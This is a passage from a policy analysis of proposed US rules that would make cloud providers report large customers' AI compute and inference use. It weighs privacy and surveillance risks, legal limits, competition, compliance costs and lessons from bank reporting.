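Semafor reported in 2023 that the White House was considering having cloud firms report on their customers, and noted fears that this could become a surveillance programme. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, understood the government's aim but said that "the details are really going to matter". Semafor's reporter added that cloud firms would have to spy extensively on their customers if officials replaced a compute threshold with qualitative warning signs. This is a good reason to prefer a numerical threshold.

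Legislators could also expand a modest reporting duty. After an incident, they might add categories of use, then samples of prompts, then users' names, and each addition would seem small because the reporting system already existed. Even the basic list of customers would show a government which provider it could pressure to influence a particular developer.

The US Constitution gives some protection against reporting requirements, mostly for the more revealing records. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the duty to report large cash transactions, and two years later it held that bank customers have no constitutional privacy right in their banks' records of them. But in 2018 it ruled that police generally need a warrant for a person's mobile-phone location history, even though a phone company holds it, because the history reveals so much about their life. Companies' capacity totals resemble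 the bank records, while a log of someone's conversations with a chatbot is at least as revealing as their movements. The Court has not ruled on either kind of AI record.

In 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let inspectors examine a customer's servers, as in the unannounced model inspections described earlier, would probably need to provide that chance.

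The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small and medium-sized providers, doubts that the emergency-powers law behind the January 2024 proposal lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely between Americans. If it is right, a duty to report American companies' inference would need a different legal basis. BSA objects that if the US government collects broad data about cloud businesses, it will find it harder to argue against other governments that do the same.

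A law could forbid officials from using the reports for unrelated investigations, and it could expire unless legislators renewed it. Both limits depend on later legislators respecting them.

### Rivals and small providers

Semafor gave an example of the conflict of interest that a reporting duty could create. Under the plan, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have had to report a start-up that bought Azure capacity to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

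Microsoft would already have known from its billing records how much capacity the start-up was buying. The duty would create new information, because the customer would have to declare what it was using the chips for and the provider would have a legal reason to run a classifier on the customer's measurements. A cloud firm with its own models could then learn how much of a competitor's computing went to training.

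To keep their figures confidential from each other, the provider and the customer could each report directly to the authority. But the provider could then no longer ask the customer to explain a mismatch before filing, so officials would receive more false discrepancies. Separating the provider's reporting staff from its AI teams would also help, although outsiders would find it hard to check.

Egan and Heim suggest that providers tell each other about customers near the threshold, but competitors could use the names of these large customers to divide up the market. This is presumably why Egan and Heim ask the government for antitrust guidance. Sending the names only to the authority avoids this problem.

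Heim and colleagues expect oversight by compute providers to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They acknowledge that the question needs a broader analysis. Their reasoning holds for a high threshold but not for a notice duty that starts at about 75 H100s (10% of the remote-access rule's limit), which would reach many small providers.

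In January 2024, Commerce considered exempting small firms and rejected the idea, because a hacker could attack from a small provider's servers as easily as from a large one's. That reason doesn't apply to large-scale inference, since a small provider doesn't have the machines for it. But a reseller with ten employees could rent out thousands of another company's accelerators, so an exemption should depend on the capacity a firm sells, not its number of staff.

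### Customers who might leave

Several commenters predicted that customers would move to foreign providers. BSA argued that American firms would bear costs that foreign competitors would not, and that making new customers wait for identity checks would drive some away. CDT added that customers might end up with less secure services. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers leave after such a rule.

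Price alone is unlikely to make a large customer switch providers, because a few thousand dollars of paperwork is trivial beside $8 million a quarter. Accelerators have also been scarce, which makes switching harder. The remote-access rule further narrows the difference between domestic and foreign providers, since foreign data centres that want controlled chips must now show their suppliers that they check their customers.

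Distrust is a better reason to expect customers to leave. A European hospital that doesn't want the US government to know about its computing might leave no matter how short the report was, and inference is relatively easy to move. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that provider oversight could make it harder for American firms to sell to foreign public bodies. A common standard among allies would remove some of the incentive to leave, but a customer that distrusts the US government may not be much happier if its own government shares reports with Washington.

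### What compliance would cost

Commerce estimated that the January 2024 proposal would cost between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest, mainly because Commerce didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837. The breakdown is more informative than the total. (Its low column adds up to slightly more than $270,000 because it spreads the start-up costs using a higher interest rate.)

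| Annual cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Running identity checks | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the identity-check programme | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certifications | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Processing reports on foreign customers and from resellers | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
| Learning the rule, setting up, teaching resellers | $41,000 | $5.6 million |

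Reporting makes up only about 9% of either total. At the high end, 84% comes from running and updating identity checks. Limiting the duty to the largest customers would avoid most of that cost.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says even the high estimate is far too low. Commerce assumed that one identity check takes 20 minutes and costs $39. The coalition cites a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a customer review took between 31 and 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews. Global banks' reviews of corporate clients are a poor guide to the cost of checking somebody who opens a small cloud account, but they are more relevant to a company that rents thousands of accelerators. For such a company, $4,500 is probably realistic, and it is less than 0.1% of one quarter's rent at the 750-chip threshold.

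Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes for each training report also looks too low. If a quarterly inference report took 40 hours at the $157 an hour that Commerce allows for a lawyer, a year of reports on one customer would cost about $25,000, compared with at least $32 million in rent. Cost is therefore a weak objection to a duty with a high threshold, but a strong one to a duty that covers every account, as the identity checks would have done.

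Critics also said that the checks wouldn't work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in 2023 that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce hackers' use of American servers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) used that finding to argue for withdrawing the underlying executive order. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) explored letting providers join an industry consortium against abuse instead of checking every customer. These criticisms concern hackers who rent a few machines under false names, which is a different problem from identifying who runs inference on thousands of accelerators.

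The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded to the cluster proposal in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). It agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government, but called computing thresholds a poor standard for risk and warned that reporting would burden open-source projects. The criticism of thresholds applies just as much to inference. The burden on open-source projects depends on who must file. Volunteers who publish a model can't report how strangers use it, but they wouldn't have to if the duty fell on the services that host the model.

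### The record of bank reporting

American financial institutions filed more than 20 million cash reports and about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that law-enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. The volume is high partly because the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since the 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money.

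The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. This figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because an investigator can find one in the Treasury's database and never contact the bank. Still, banks and officials handle many reports for each one that proves useful.

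Complying with the anti-money-laundering rules costs small banks proportionally more than large ones. In a 2020 study of 11 banks, the GAO found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest.

Penalties encourage banks to report too much, a problem the economist Előd Takáts described as "crying wolf". A bank that fails to report a crime risks a fine, while one that reports an innocent customer usually pays only for the paperwork. As fines rise, banks report more doubtful cases, until officials can no longer tell which ones matter.

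The January 2024 proposal could have led cloud firms to over-report. Commerce estimated that a training report would cost about $39 to file, while the maximum penalty for a violation would be at least $250,000. For a provider that expected the maximum, filing would be cheaper if the chance of being penalized for not filing was more than about one in 6,400. Because the duty was loosely worded, a cautious provider would have reported almost any customer with a lot of accelerators.

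A numerical threshold for inference would remove most of that guesswork and produce a manageable number of reports. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Leaving resale aside, at most 27,000 customers could have averaged 750 or more. Quarterly reports on that many customers would total about 107,000 a year, less than half of one per cent of the bank total. The true number would be far lower, because a few companies hold most of the chips. With a threshold of 75 H100s, the maximum would be more than a million reports a year, which an authority would struggle to read.

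Too little enforcement leads to under-reporting, as it did before 1985, when some banks ignored their duty to file. If providers faced large penalties for failing to file above a fixed numerical threshold, but none for misjudging a customer's intentions, they would have a reason to file the required reports but not to report every customer.

### Choosing among the remedies

| Problem | Design choice | What it gives up |
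|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Ban routine collection of prompts | Reports can't confirm what people used the model for |
| Stored Communications Act | Customers report on themselves | An independent source for customers' names |
| Trade secrets | Ranges instead of exact figures | Matching of one company's filing against another's |
| Surveillance | Limits on use and an expiry date | Help with unrelated crimes; continuity if the law lapses |
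| Providers that compete with customers | Separate filings to the authority | The chance to resolve innocent mismatches first |
| Small providers | A high threshold based on capacity sold | Early notice of customers that split their work |
| Customers leaving | A common standard with allies | Speed, and probably some strictness |
| Over-reporting | A numerical trigger | Reports on small but suspicious users |

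Having customers report on themselves has the most serious drawback of these choices, because a company that officials have never heard of could fail to file. Congress could solve this with a narrow exception to the Stored Communications Act that lets providers report only a large customer's name, capacity, hours and sites.

Without an exception, providers could report how many customers they have above the threshold and those customers' combined capacity, without naming them. If Marlstone reported 14 such customers and only 13 filed, officials would know that one was missing and could subpoena its name, if another law allowed it. This would take longer than a report with names, and it wouldn't work if a provider had so few large customers that the total identified them.
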